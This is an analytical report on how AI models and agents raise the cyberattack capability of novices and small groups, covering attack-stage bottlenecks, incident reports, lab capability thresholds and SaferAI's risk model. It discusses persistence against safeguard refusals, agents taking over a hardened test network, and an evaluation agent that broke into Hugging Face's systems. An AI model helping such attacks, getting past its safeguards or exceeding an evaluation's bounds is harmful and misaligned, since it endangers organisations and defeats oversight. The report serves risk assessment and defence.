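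In relative terms, the novice gains much more from AI-written code than the expert does. Raising the novice's chance of completing the first step from 0.05 to 0.8 makes the whole attack 16 times as likely to succeed, but it still works only once in 6,250 attempts. Even when both have equally good tools, the expert is 75 times as likely to succeed. If generated code were all that AI offered, it would be reasonable to conclude that novices posed little threat with an attack like this one, unless a great many of them tried it.

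An agent changes that conclusion because it can help with every step. In the last column, it improves the novice's chances by a factor of 2.5 at getting in, 7.5 at reaching the right machines and 1.5 at the last step. Together these improvements multiply the chance of success by 28, on top of the 16 from better tools, so the novice succeeds 450 times as often as before and at more than a third of the expert's unaided rate. Someone who tested the steps one at a time could easily miss this. The improvement at the last step, for instance, would by itself only take the novice from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 67,000.

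The expert can use an agent too. If it raised the expert's four chances to 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the attack would succeed 4.3% of the time. The expert would gain about 3 percentage points and the novice less than half a point, although the novice's relative gain would be far larger. If everyone made the same number of attempts, novices would account for most of the extra successes only if they outnumbered experts by about seven to one.

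The table also doesn't account for retries. Someone who makes ten independent tries at a step with a 10% chance of success will get through at least once about 65% of the time. An agent can make those tries with little effort, so it can get past a bottleneck through persistence as well as skill, provided the failures don't alert anyone.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for bottlenecks in real attacks, but defines them as the stages that take the most time, expertise or other resources, rather than the stages where attacks fail. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, argue that AI is dangerous in this field mainly because it could drastically reduce the resources needed for stages that used to take rare expertise or months of work.

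The researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on past incidents. From these they chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks on unreported flaws. They divided the attacks into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a model of intrusions from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

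To estimate costs, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet attack of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. Each expert estimated how many working days and how much money a moderately skilled Google security expert would need to repeat two of the attacks without AI. The researchers converted the working time to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

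| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares malware and other tools | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines remotely | 6% | 3 |
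| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or does damage | 18% | 5 |

Preparing tools was both the largest cost and the most frequent bottleneck. Code generation affects this stage most directly, so the survey supports the view that generated code matters. Even if AI made the tools free, about 64% of the cost would remain, so costs would not collapse. But an attacker with a fixed budget could afford roughly 50% more attacks, which would be a serious increase.

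Some of the averages depend heavily on one case. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, a state espionage campaign from 2020.

The bigger problem with using the estimates to judge novices is that the estimates are for experts. A stage that takes an expert three weeks may be impossible for a novice however long they spend on it, and few novices would attempt anything like Stuxnet. A stage can also take a lot of effort without being likely to fail, because an expert's tools may take months to build and then work reliably. The survey is therefore a better guide to where AI could save skilled people work than to where it would let unskilled people succeed.

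Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an early 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Suppose, very roughly, that the model saves the same shares of an attacker's work at the corresponding stages. It would then cut the total work of an attack by about 11% through preparing tools, 4% through keeping hidden control of machines, 2% through reconnaissance and less than 1% through exploitation. Preparing tools would bring the largest saving, even though the model was better at avoiding detection.

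The scores are out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations of a failed approach, whereas the agents that took over AISI's hardened network in 2026 built and repaired their own tools. The figures for each stage's share of the work may stay useful for longer, because they describe attacks carried out without AI.

### Gains at each stage

Trials with novices have covered only some of the activities in an attack, so the ratings below are judgements based on tests of models, observed attacks and what less skilled attackers could already do.

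| Activity | Likely gain for less skilled attackers | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing text | Moderate, mostly in volume and fluency | Victims' opinions and researchers' observations, which conflict | Medium |
| Routine scripts | Large saving of time, but little new ability where free tools exist | Tests of generated code; scripts found in real campaigns | High |
| Adapting public exploits to unpatched systems | Large | Agents seen in real attacks; tests of agents | Medium to high |
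| Work inside a defended network | Small with a chatbot, possibly large with an agent | Simulated networks, mostly without active defenders | Low |
| Staying undetected | Small, and sometimes negative | Noisy traces left by real agents | Medium |
| Attacking industrial systems | Small so far | One simulated system and one official forecast | Low |
| Turning access into money | Small | Scattered reports about criminal markets | Low |

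Less skilled attackers probably gain most from AI on tasks where failure is obvious. An exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) either works or doesn't, so a person or an AI agent can keep trying. Other failures are harder to recognize, since an intruder may set off an alarm without knowing it, and the sender of an unconvincing email just gets no reply.

Evidence from the security company Proofpoint is mixed on whether AI improves phishing. Two-thirds of the ransomware victims it surveyed said AI had made the attack more effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. 40% said the attack got past their controls because the first message looked legitimate. But *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk by Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson about a fraud group whose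 messages got worse after it adopted AI. The text often didn't match the subject line or the attachment, and some messages were blank.

The accounts are compatible, because the survey covers only attacks that succeeded, while Larson also sees attempts that fail. Victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a message, so their opinions are weak evidence about its effect. The fraud group's earlier messages were already sophisticated, so their quality could fall. Someone who writes badly, or doesn't know the victim's language, could still benefit from AI. Phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data has stayed steady, which gives no sign that this benefit has been large in attacks on organisations.

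The main doubt about routine AI-written scripts is how much they add to what attackers can already buy. MSSP Alert reports that in campaigns the computer company HP analysed, attackers bought most of the components on hacking forums and made only small changes to them. HP also saw more scripts with signs of AI assistance, and thinks AI helps attackers work faster and more cheaply. All About Industries' *AI-Powered Attacks Overcome Defenses* reports HP's finding that even low-quality campaigns were getting past companies' defences.

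The largest gain is probably in adapting public exploits, which less skilled attackers traditionally couldn't do. Researchers often publish demonstration code for a known flaw, but an attacker still has to make it work on unpatched systems. An AI agent can do this by trial and error. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours after demonstration code was published. Speed alone doesn't prove that AI was involved, since skilled people can also work quickly. Sophos acknowledges that AI assistance often leaves no trace in investigators' data, and thinks it is more extensive than any security company can document.

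The exposed server that Google found is firmer evidence, because researchers could examine the attacker's own system. But Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Larson describes a less successful case from August 2026, when attackers had models write exploits for a chain of three browser flaws, using the notes published with the fixes. The exploits often misbehaved and made so much noise that defenders could easily spot them.

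Attackers have also used AI on flaws that have no fix yet, known as zero-days. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes an exploit that could bypass two-factor authentication using a flaw that a model appears to have found. Google thinks AI lowers the barrier to developing such exploits. The case suggests criminals can now do more than before, but it is poor evidence about novices, because finding the right flaw and using it profitably may still have taken experienced people.

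Work inside a defended network is the hardest activity to rate. AISI's tests suggest that an agent could do much of it for a novice, but nobody has tested novices' agents against a competent security team. Few of the accounts Anthropic banned had asked for help moving between machines. Anthropic expects that, as more people ask for the same techniques, the scaffolding around a model will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous users from the rest. Whether the need for scaffolding keeps less skilled attackers out depends on how easily they can get good scaffolding, some of which is already open source.

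Attackers want help staying undetected, which was the most common aim among the banned accounts. But agents can leave noisy traces even when they succeed, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, so attackers may be getting less of this help than they hope. A model may be able to disguise a file from antivirus software, but an agent that tries thousands of actions inside a network can still be detected.

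An agent that sets off alarms can partly make up for it by working fast. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on AISI's hardened network, an attack that started at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. At its fastest, it would finish before midnight. The alarms would do little to protect a company whose staff read them only during working hours.

Industrial systems combine ordinary computers with equipment that controls physical processes. An attacker may need to understand both, and a mistake could shut a plant down before the attacker achieves anything else. One model has completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, so agents can do some of this work. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that faster exploitation would increase the threat to critical infrastructure, particularly to industrial equipment with weak security. We can infer little from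 either the test or the forecast about what a novice could do to a real plant.

Attackers earn nothing from access to a system until they use or sell it. AI can help with part of this. It can draft messages to victims, and the misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued included finding sensitive documents in large collections of files. AI can't as easily provide a trustworthy buyer or a safe way to move money. Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, reports rising prices for stolen access to AI services. Less skilled thieves could profit from this, but the higher prices come from demand for AI and have little to do with AI-written code.

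### Small groups and unskilled people

In September 2026, Google described an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents did their own troubleshooting and compromised thousands of logins, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger, richer groups.

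However, an attacker with few resources can still be skilled. SecurityWeek identifies this attacker as TeamPCP, a group that has developed its own malware and has been attacking widely used public stores of open-source software since March 2026. People who develop their own tools rank as "advanced" on the STIX skill scale. The attacker had also broken into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents. The case is good evidence that AI can replace extra staff for a skilled group, but weak evidence of how much it helps people who could not have broken in by themselves.

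Less skilled attackers may still benefit indirectly. TeamPCP's malware is publicly available, and Google expects others to imitate the group. In November 2025, Google had already concluded that a maturing underground market in AI tools had lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers with few resources. A novice who buys such a tool doesn't have to get round a mainstream model's safeguards. But the tool increases what novices can do only to the extent that it improves on the tools criminals already sold.

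Larson called the claim that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments don't match what the code does. She thinks AI makes attackers faster and more productive, but that the quality of the result still depends on the person using it.

If Larson is right, less skilled attackers are the worst placed to use generated code, because they are the least able to notice its faults. This argument is strong when a person has to check the code, but weaker for agents, which can run the code and see whether it works. Lower quality also doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims, since AI makes it easier to send more messages. Larson's examples are good evidence of careless work, but they don't include a count of victims, so they are weak evidence that AI makes attacks less effective overall.

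### The British forecast to 2027

The NCSC published its assessment in May 2025, and most of the period it covers has now passed. Its forecast about known flaws has held up well. The agency said AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without security fixes and shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use, which had already fallen to days. It also expected AI mostly to improve existing methods. In November 2026 Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly described attackers as "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale" (quoted in Matthews).

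The forecast about automation looks less accurate. The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In April 2026, Google had not yet seen widespread mass attacks by agents, according to SecurityBrief UK. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that in September Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack. Two months later, Google announced what Otto calls the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

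That could refute the forecast only if the attack was "advanced", and many specialists would say it wasn't, because the attacker's system relied on known flaws and a person had set it up. "Unlikely" also means a probability of roughly 25% to 35% on the British government's scale, so the event could happen without the forecast being wrong. AISI's results challenge the agency's reasoning more, because they suggest that by late 2026 a skilled person was no longer always necessary, at least in a laboratory.

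The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That forecast now looks too narrow, because a model that OpenAI had already paid to train took over AISI's hardened network at low cost, although its safeguards were off.

The agency expected skilled criminals to get round models' safeguards and sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would help novices "from a low base", mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. That phrase fits the modest results of the chatbot trials and the four-step example, where generated code made a tiny chance of success 16 times larger but still tiny. The forecast assumed that novices would need skilled criminals to supply the tools, but RAND's re-test with Claude Code suggests that some novices could now do without them, if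 the model's safeguards don't block the request.

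## Capability thresholds and numerical risk models

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before they can see what attackers will do with it. They usually test the model and add safeguards once its ability passes a level fixed in advance, called a capability threshold. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried a more ambitious method: estimating in dollars how much more damage attackers would do with AI's help.

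### Cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, a "critical capability level".

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before release |
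| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release |

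None of these definitions mentions the attacker's skill, although both companies mention skill or resources in their thresholds for other weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help to "novices", people with a basic technical background in the field. Google DeepMind's equivalent covers help to people with low to medium resources.

The difference may reflect the size of the harm the companies have in mind. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the damage from all cybercrime in the same range. If each successful attack did $50,000 of damage, it would take two million of them to cause even $100 billion. A model could therefore double the number of amateur fraudsters without coming near a threshold. OpenAI says,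 however, that its other safeguards also address smaller harms.

It is also unclear how much a model must help human attackers to meet the High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the threshold vague and warns that AI might help people enormously before it automates their attacks. OpenAI later explained that the threshold includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That wording covers models that advise attackers well, not just those that carry out attacks, but only for attacks that few less-skilled people would attempt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, so the company grades models on two scales.

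Google DeepMind's definition is closer to a measure of risk, because it refers to expected harm. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company says its cyber risk modelling covers how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks. It measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, since comparing each model only with the last one could miss a gradual increase.

But the problem partly returns when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may take into account that another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, so its own release would add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer uses it, nobody is responsible for the total risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little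 external accountability.

### Which models have reached them

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, a decision it explains in its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

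Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

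These results are impressive, but they cover one browser and one operating system, not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far this success would carry over to others. Astra failed 70% of the medium tasks in Irregular's tests, which suggests that it would not carry over everywhere. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution.

According to ConductAtlas's summary of the model's documentation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the "alert threshold" for cyber but not the critical level. The alert threshold is an early warning that a model may be approaching the critical level.

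### Ability as a stand-in for harm

The best argument for thresholds is that developers can act on them before anyone is harmed. After the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Data on real attacks could not have prompted these steps, because the breach and malware counts available in 2026 mostly described 2025.

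With thresholds, developers also do not have to estimate how many criminals there are or how often they attack. If a test shows convincingly that a model cannot do something, nobody can use the model to do it, however many people try. The model's ability therefore sets a rough upper limit on harm, and a developer whose model is far below a threshold can reasonably end the assessment there.

Above the threshold, the method is much less useful. Murray and colleagues object that developers who do not measure risk cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it or whether the reduction is enough. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a person who made eight attempts would have about a 50% chance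 of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring accounts. The refusal rate alone does not show whether the remaining damage would be trivial or enormous, because that also depends on how many people try, how persistent they are and what they would attack.

A model's danger also depends on more than its ability. Agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the breach and the finding about Astra led OpenAI to change its safety practices, and the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

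The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear cyber thresholds are "inherently difficult" to establish because new vulnerabilities keep emerging while others get patched. The same capability can therefore be very useful to an attacker one year and of little use the next.

### The SaferAI model, step by step

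Murray and colleagues at SaferAI and other institutions published their alternative in December 2025. They calculate the basic risk sum first without AI and then for attackers who have AI of a given ability.

They first chose attacks by combining RAND's five levels of operational capacity with types of target and methods of attack, and keeping nine combinations that were realistic, distinct, historically common and likely to benefit from AI. The last column of the table shows how the estimated yearly damage changed when attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

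| Attacker | Attack | Target | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Smaller businesses, regional banks | Up, the largest relative rise |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Data-rich organisations such as clinics and law firms | Up |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Smaller businesses | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Up |
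| OC3 | Ransomware, through a flaw in a public-facing application | Smaller businesses | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware, through a flaw in a public-facing application | Large businesses | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of control systems | Regional electricity company | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of control systems | Major electricity company | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Large defence contractor | Down |

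The baseline came from crime statistics, case studies and news reports, and an expert reviewed each version. Most of the figures covered the previous two or three years, and the researchers assume that AI gave attackers negligible help in that period. As evidence, they note that in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only five of the 40 tasks (12.5%) on one hacking benchmark. But that result means AI was already of some use on easy problems. If attackers were using it, the baseline is slightly too high and the uplift slightly too low.

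For the chance of success, the researchers went through the ATT&CK tactics and kept those whose failure would ruin the attack. They estimated the chance of each tactic on the assumption that the one before it had worked, and multiplied:

chance of success = P(first tactic) × P(second, if the first succeeds) × P(third, if the second succeeds) × …

Where AI was likely to help with some of a tactic's techniques more than others, they split the tactic into its techniques. Suppose a tactic has two independent techniques, each with a 30% chance of working. If the attacker needs both, the tactic succeeds 9% of the time. If either is enough, it succeeds 51% of the time when the attacker can try both, and 30% when there is only time to try one.

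The researchers then used two benchmarks to connect AI's test scores with these numbers. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to report. It has no difficulty ranking, so the researchers used a language model to help order its tasks. They assigned one benchmark to each factor and asked for estimates such as how many attackers there would be, or how often they would get in, if AI could solve a given task and every easier one.

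The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Its ten factors and five tasks per benchmark required about 50 estimates from each person. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. Because this took so much time, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios, telling it to answer as five imaginary experts. They also used it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the human experts' answers. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

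The last step, Monte Carlo simulation, turns these ranges into a range for the total. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Using the same expert for every factor in a draw preserves the experts' disagreements in the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes nothing. Half the draws give 16 times the baseline damage and half give no change, so the average is 8.5 times the baseline. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of only about 5 times the baseline.

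### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help attackers. Two of them have formulas:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ baseline chance of success

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (baseline attackers × baseline attempts per attacker)

In the earlier example of noisy agents, attackers made ten times as many attempts (a volume uplift of 10) but succeeded half as often (an efficacy uplift of 0.5), so damage rose fivefold. Target uplift, which has no formula, is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims.

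With 2025 AI, efficacy rose in seven scenarios but not in the other two, espionage and data theft with bought passwords. Volume rose most in amateur phishing and in data theft with bought passwords. AI therefore raised the expected damage from this type of data theft even though it did not make each attempt more likely to succeed.

The evidence on target uplift was mixed. More criminals attacked smaller businesses with ransomware, but the number attacking large businesses hardly changed. Better AI drew relatively more attackers to large electricity companies, but successful attacks still grew faster against small ones.

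### What produced the increases

The increases from AI were not consistently larger for amateurs or for professionals. This appears to conflict with the "skill-levelling" suspected in trials with novices, but the nine scenarios are a poor test of it because they differ in targets and methods as well as attackers.

The researchers used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to divide each total increase among the four factors. For example, if the number of attackers doubles and the chance of success rises by half, damage triples. The attackers' share of the increase is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, and the success rate's share is 37%. No single factor had the largest share in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts did not have the largest share in any.

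The finding about attempts looks doubtful after the events of 2026. The simulated experts argued that fear of the police or lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Some human experts thought AI would save a ransomware group so much technical work that it could attack far more often, while others doubted that a group would want the attention. In the intrusions that Britain's NCSC described in November 2026, agents helped attackers mainly by trying many things quickly and cheaply, which favours the view that groups could attack more often.

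The published account is inconsistent about which tactics AI helps with most. The summary lists Execution (running malicious code), Impact and Initial Access, while the main text adds Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. Neither list is much of a guide to where defenders should spend money, because the order varied between scenarios and the chance of Initial Access sometimes fell.

Neither list could have reflected much of the effect of generated code in any case. Generated code most directly affects the preparation of tools, which belongs to the Resource Development tactic. Where the researchers fix that tactic's chance of success at 100%, the benefit of better tools appears in other parts of the calculation, so readers cannot tell from the output how much of the extra damage comes from code.

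### Human and simulated experts

In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. For current AI, the human experts' estimates even assumed a weaker system, one that could solve a Cybench task that took the fastest team 11 minutes. The simulated experts' estimates assumed a system that could solve a task that took the fastest team 43 minutes.

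The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. These errors multiply, so if the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 37.

It is hard to tell whether the human or the simulated experts were more accurate. The humans' average lay above the middle half of their distribution because a few very high estimates pulled it up. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts agreed more with one another, possibly only because all five were versions of the same language model. They also sometimes predicted less danger from an AI that could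 solve harder tasks, which is illogical because that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated estimates are too low, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the model may still help compare scenarios. Even that seems optimistic, since human experts estimated the uplift in only one of the nine scenarios.

### Weak points of the model

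Damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. A rise in most of them was likely from the start, because the researchers had deliberately left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference.

The two falls, in large-company ransomware and in espionage, are more surprising. The simulated experts argued that 2025 tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, and Meta's security experts completed slightly fewer phases of their challenges with a language model than without one. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

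The researchers calculate the average for a quantity by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. This average can fall even when the most likely value rises, if the highest value drops enough. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $20 million. The average is about $4.1 million. If an expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $1.5 million, with a range of $1 million to $2.5 million, the average falls 61%, to about $1.6 million. The falls in the researchers' estimates are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered anyone.

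The prediction of the biggest rise, in amateur phishing, relies on hacking scores because neither benchmark tests whether AI can write a persuasive email. The simulated experts expected AI to help personalise messages and research victims, but phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data has stayed steady, which gives that expectation little support so far. The rise is also relative, so it doesn't show how much money would be lost. Tripling a fraud that costs $10 million a year would add $20 million, less than the $100 million added by a 10% increase in ransomware that costs $1 billion.

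Attackers do not publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so there is little good baseline data, and nobody knows how often most steps of an attack succeed. Small errors in the estimates compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If an attack needs six tactics to succeed and each estimate is 10% too high, the estimated probability that the whole attack succeeds is 77% too high.

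Multiplying the tactics' probabilities of success also assumes that every tactic is necessary. Real attackers can find a way around one, as the AI models did on AISI's hardened network when they bypassed the outer machines. A calculation that assumed they had to break into those machines would have underestimated their chance of success. This error becomes more serious as agents get better at finding other routes.

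Assuming static defences has the opposite effect, raising the estimates. The researchers left out any response by defenders because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They may well be right at first, but leaving out defenders is a large omission over several years. If better defences halve the chance of success at just one tactic, they halve the expected damage, cancelling a doubling elsewhere in the model. The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance of getting such access as another factor, which refusal tests like OpenAI's could help estimate.

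For less skilled attackers, the model's most serious gap is in attacks they could not previously attempt, such as the researchers' example of script kiddies attacking the equipment in a uranium processing plant. The baseline for these attacks is zero, so there is nothing to multiply. The researchers excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, which left invoice fraud as the only OC1 scenario. That scenario doesn't involve moving through a network or evading defences, so the model is of almost no use for estimating the risk from a novice whose agent takes over a company.

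Still, dividing the problem into factors helps people see where they disagree. One argument in the experts' workshop was that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware group is not technical. The LockBit group, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, and some doubted that victims would pay a group with no reputation. This specific disagreement is about the number of attackers, and police or researchers could look for evidence to settle it. A dispute over whether a model is "High" or "Critical" is much harder to settle with evidence.

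### The "saturated" case in 2026

Murray and colleagues calculated the damage for two levels of AI capability. Their "state of the art" case represented AI as of October 2025. For the Cybench benchmark, they based this case on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks Anthropic ran.

The best system they knew of had solved only five of BountyBench's 47 tasks, those ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To place the system on their scale, they added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within that total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. They had no better way to use a single scale, but the mismatch shows how loosely a benchmark score is tied to any particular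 ability.

The "saturated" case describes AI that can solve the hardest BountyBench task and a Cybench task ranked 38th of 42. Expected damage was higher in this case than with 2025 AI. The simulated experts often attributed the increase to AI being able to do far more once it got past certain narrow bottlenecks. In the scenario about a major electricity company, they thought that 2025 AI gave no real help with sophisticated exploits but that AI at the saturated level probably would.

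Astra appears to have passed that bottleneck. It found unknown flaws in hardened software and turned them into working attacks, which is closer to the saturated case than to the 2025 one. Strictly, the saturated case applies only to a model that can solve the specified tasks, and Astra's 100% score was on a different test, ExploitBench. But the saturated case is now the better starting assumption for an attacker with unrestricted access to the best models. The right assumption for an ordinary customer, who has to get past the safeguards, is probably somewhere between the two cases.

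The scale also ends at the saturated case, in which a model solves every task. A model that could do much more would get the same score, so Cybench and BountyBench would not measure further progress. The researchers chose these benchmarks partly because 2025 AI was far from solving all their tasks, but that advantage has been shrinking. New estimates would need harder benchmarks and another round of expert judgement, which took weeks or months for a single scenario. By comparison, OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to confirming it in 25 days.

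## What organisations should change in their risk assessments

A company that assesses its own cyber risk has a smaller task than SaferAI's researchers had. It needs to know only how often criminals are likely to attack it, how often they would succeed and what a successful attack would cost, not how many criminals there are. Many companies get these estimates from standard methods, most of which predate AI agents. The methods still work, but some of the inputs need to change.

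### How four standard methods treat attackers

| Method | Attacker capability | Attack frequency | Existence of exploit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | Compared with the strength of the defences | Estimated directly | No separate input |
| NIST SP 800-30 | Rated from very low to very high | Rated as the likelihood that an attack starts | No separate input |
| CVSS version 4 | Not rated | Not rated | Its absence can lower the score |
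| EPSS | Not rated | Chance that anyone will be seen exploiting the flaw within 30 days | One of many inputs |

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), much like the basic risk formula, multiplies the frequency of losses by their size. It calculates that frequency by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds. The number of attempts depends partly on how much effort an attack takes, so it should rise as AI makes attack code easier to write.

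FAIR analysts estimate an attack's chance of success by placing attackers and defences on one scale, which ranks attackers by percentile. A defence rated 80 should stop all but the most capable 20%. These ratings can mislead when AI makes all attackers more capable. For example, an attacker at the 60th percentile last year may still be there, because the others have improved too, while a defence that used to stop 80% of attackers now stops only 65%. An analyst who reviews only the attackers' ratings would miss the change. The defence's rating has to come down even if nobody has altered the defence.

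NIST, the American standards agency, published the first revision of its risk assessment guide, SP 800-30, in 2012. An assessor using the guide rates an attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets, then how likely an attack is to start and how likely it is to do harm. The "Moderate" label covers scores from 21 to 79 out of 100, so a likelihood could rise from 25 to 75 without changing its label. Organisations that use the labels should also keep the scores, or they could miss much of AI's effect.

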